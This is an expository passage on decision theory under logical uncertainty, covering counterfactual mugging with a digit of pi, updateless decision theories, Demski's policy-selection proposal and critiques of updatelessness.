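Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for when two BRIAs play a game repeatedly and each tries to maximise only its reward on the current round. If an outcome, or a mixture of outcomes, gives each player strictly more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, then some pair of BRIAs converges to play arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, every BRIA earns at least that guaranteed amount in the limit, provided it considers all very simple hypotheses.

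In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player can guarantee itself one point by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player two. So two BRIAs can converge to cooperating almost all the time. Suppose they cooperate on 98% of rounds and each estimates 1.9 points. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3 points, its promise exceeds their estimates, so they have to test it. In the proof, they use shared randomness to schedule these tests on rounds when the other player defects. The hypothesis then earns one point per test instead of the promised three, so the agent can keep rejecting it.

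On an ordinary round, the same hypothesis would have earned the full three points. The agents keep cooperating because of when they run their tests, and the theorem doesn't imply that two agents with different designers would have matching test schedules. The theorem also allows pairs of agents that earn barely more than one point each.

Like logical induction, the theory guarantees nothing by any particular date. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, and they require only that the agent learn. The theory doesn't protect an agent that faces an important decision only once. The agent also ignores how its choice affects later rounds, so it may accept a small reward today that ruins all its future options. And the theory sets a time limit on hypotheses but doesn't penalize time used within that limit, so the agent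 must still calculate whether a particular computation is worth doing.

### Paying because of a digit that could not have been otherwise

Free information can't reduce an agent's expected utility in an ordinary decision, because

E[max_a U(a | b′)] ≥ max_a U(a | b).

The agent can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have before. But this assumes that the payoffs don't depend on how the agent would respond to the information.

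*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* discusses a version of the counterfactual mugging thought experiment in which a digit of π replaces the coin toss. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells an agent that it has looked up the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

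An agent that has computed the digit refuses, since paying costs $100 and brings it nothing. An agent that chose its policy before it knew the digit, and gave each parity 50%, would have compared two policies. Refusing is worth nothing. Paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

It would therefore have agreed to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses a related problem by Wei Dai, in which someone must write a decision algorithm now for an agent that will later be able to compute the digit. If she thinks the digit is equally likely to be odd or even, she will probably want the algorithm to pay even when it has a proof that the digit is unfavourable.

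Updateless decision theories endorse paying, because the agent doesn't revise its policy after it learns the digit. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes them as meant for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any observation, including ones it doesn't make. Someone who thinks a fair problem should depend only on the agent's response to what it actually observes will see the $10,000 as a reward for irrelevant behaviour.

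It isn't clear that the problem is well defined when it uses a digit of π. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considered a case in which the digit is odd. Omega then has to determine whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this, but a correct verification would have shown that the digit was odd. Omega could ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned, but that is a question about unreliable calculation. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* identifies the same obstacle, that Omega has to evaluate a statement of the form "if a digit of π were different, the agent would do this".

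One could add the false statement about the digit to PA and look for a proof of what the agent does, accepting the proof only if it is much shorter than any refutation of the statement. But the answer may depend on details of the proof system, as with the earlier attempts to define logical counterfactuals by proof length.

### Choosing a policy early and thinking later

Soares and Fallenstein named policy selection, along with logical counterfactuals, as a promising direction for decision theory. Policy selection is fairly simple in principle for an agent that is uncertain only about the world. The agent lists its possible observations and decides what to do after each one.

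Logical uncertainty makes this much harder, as *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains. As an agent proves more theorems, it also becomes a better reasoner. The early agent can't write down a response to every possible result of its later thinking, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't fully understand. The post compares this to a person trying to direct a more capable AI system, and calls logical updatelessness one of the central open problems in decision theory.

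Abram Demski proposed a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). To make its nth decision, the agent first runs a logical inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. It uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy, a program that takes the inductor's beliefs after n steps and returns an action. So the agent can use everything the inductor has learned by step n, but only in the way it chose after f(n) steps, when it knew less.

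Suppose n is a million and f(n) is a thousand. If the digit takes 5,000 steps to compute, the early probabilities are still about 50%, and the agent chooses a policy of paying Omega. If it takes 500 steps, the agent already knows the digit when it chooses and will refuse if the digit is even. With a slower-growing f, the agent would also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but it would choose its policies with cruder beliefs and take longer to start making sensible choices.

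Policy selection also does well in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. If f(n) is small enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice of policy, the agent chooses to take one box, and the predictor expects this. Policy selection also resists a form of blackmail in which a predictor sends a letter demanding money. The predictor sends it if a rare disaster is about to happen or the agent will pay on receiving it, but not if both are true. An agent that has read the letter may take paying as evidence that there is no disaster. The early agent can see that a policy of paying doesn't change how often disasters happen, so it chooses to refuse.

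The method fails on Troll Bridge. As long as f(n) keeps growing, however slowly, the early stage eventually contains the troublesome proof, and from then on the agent refuses to cross except when it explores. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to choose f. The agent also can't reconsider its policy after further thought unless the policy happens to provide for that.

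### Which facts count as known at the start?

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked whether one would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of π with the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or 0. Few people would pay $100 on the grounds that 0 might have been odd. But the parity of 0 and the parity of the 10,000th digit of π are both logically necessary, and differ only in how much work it takes to establish them. An agent that is updateless about logic has to decide where between these two cases to stop paying.

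Removing the axioms from the agent's starting knowledge doesn't help. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a universal inductor, roughly a logical inductor that never receives any theorems. Once this inductor has seen enough digits of π, it gives high probability to the correct later digits, without any information connecting them to arithmetic. This happens because a short program prints π, so its infinite string of digits has very low Kolmogorov complexity. A string that agrees with π for a long time and then departs from it has a higher complexity, because a program has to specify where the change occurs.

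Getting sensible probabilities from the starting point also takes computation, and the agent might or might not want its policy to respond to each result. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment on Demski's post that the agent could use its beliefs after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use its beliefs after f(n) steps. This adds a level but still requires choosing f. According to another comment, an agent that treats too little as known may give up control to beings that don't exist, for the sake of logically impossible worlds, while an agent that treats too much as known may miss opportunities to cooperate with others.

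Demski suspects that no starting point is uniquely correct. Someone outside the problem can substitute one agent for another and see what happens. The agent itself has only its beliefs at different stages of computation, and these differ about what depends on its choice.

This was still unresolved in 2025. That year, Demski and colleagues published results on self-modification that give a reason to want updatelessness, since an agent that expects to refuse Omega later would, if it could, rewrite itself now to pay. But they don't specify which mathematical facts the agent should treat as uncertain when it makes that choice. People were still citing Demski's 2017 proposal in March 2026. He had warned about the choice of f, and there still seems to be no agreed rule for making it.

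### The case for using what one knows

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Martín Soto questions whether the agent should want this at all. He grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs to maximise expected value according to its early beliefs. But those beliefs may be poor, and committing to a policy because of them can prevent the agent from learning better. He thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments.

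He also expects them to coordinate badly. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if their demands total more than that. Each commits early to demanding $60 so that the other's commitment can't influence it. Both get nothing, although either could have had $40 by waiting to see the other's demand and asking for the rest. Some readers replied that trapped beliefs and races to commit are signs of bad reasoning, and that an updateless agent could keep improving its policy as it thinks. That would help, but each improvement uses facts the agent has learned since, and may remove the commitment that made it worth paying Omega.

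The argument for paying also depends on how Omega chose its terms. With a coin, Omega can fix the terms before the toss, so it can't favour itself. But the digits of π are already settled. Someone who has computed the 10,000th digit can arrange to collect $100 if it is even and to pay $10,000 if it is odd, knowing that she will never have to pay. Suppose that a fraction q of those who offer such deals cheat like this, and the agent can't tell which ones. A policy of paying then earns an average of

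(1 − q) × $4,950 − q × $100

per deal. This is positive as long as fewer than 98% of them cheat. If the prize were $200 instead of $10,000, an honest deal would be worth only $50, and paying would lose money once more than a third of them cheated. So even an agent that ignores its proof about the digit has to estimate whether the person making the offer had the same proof when she set the terms.
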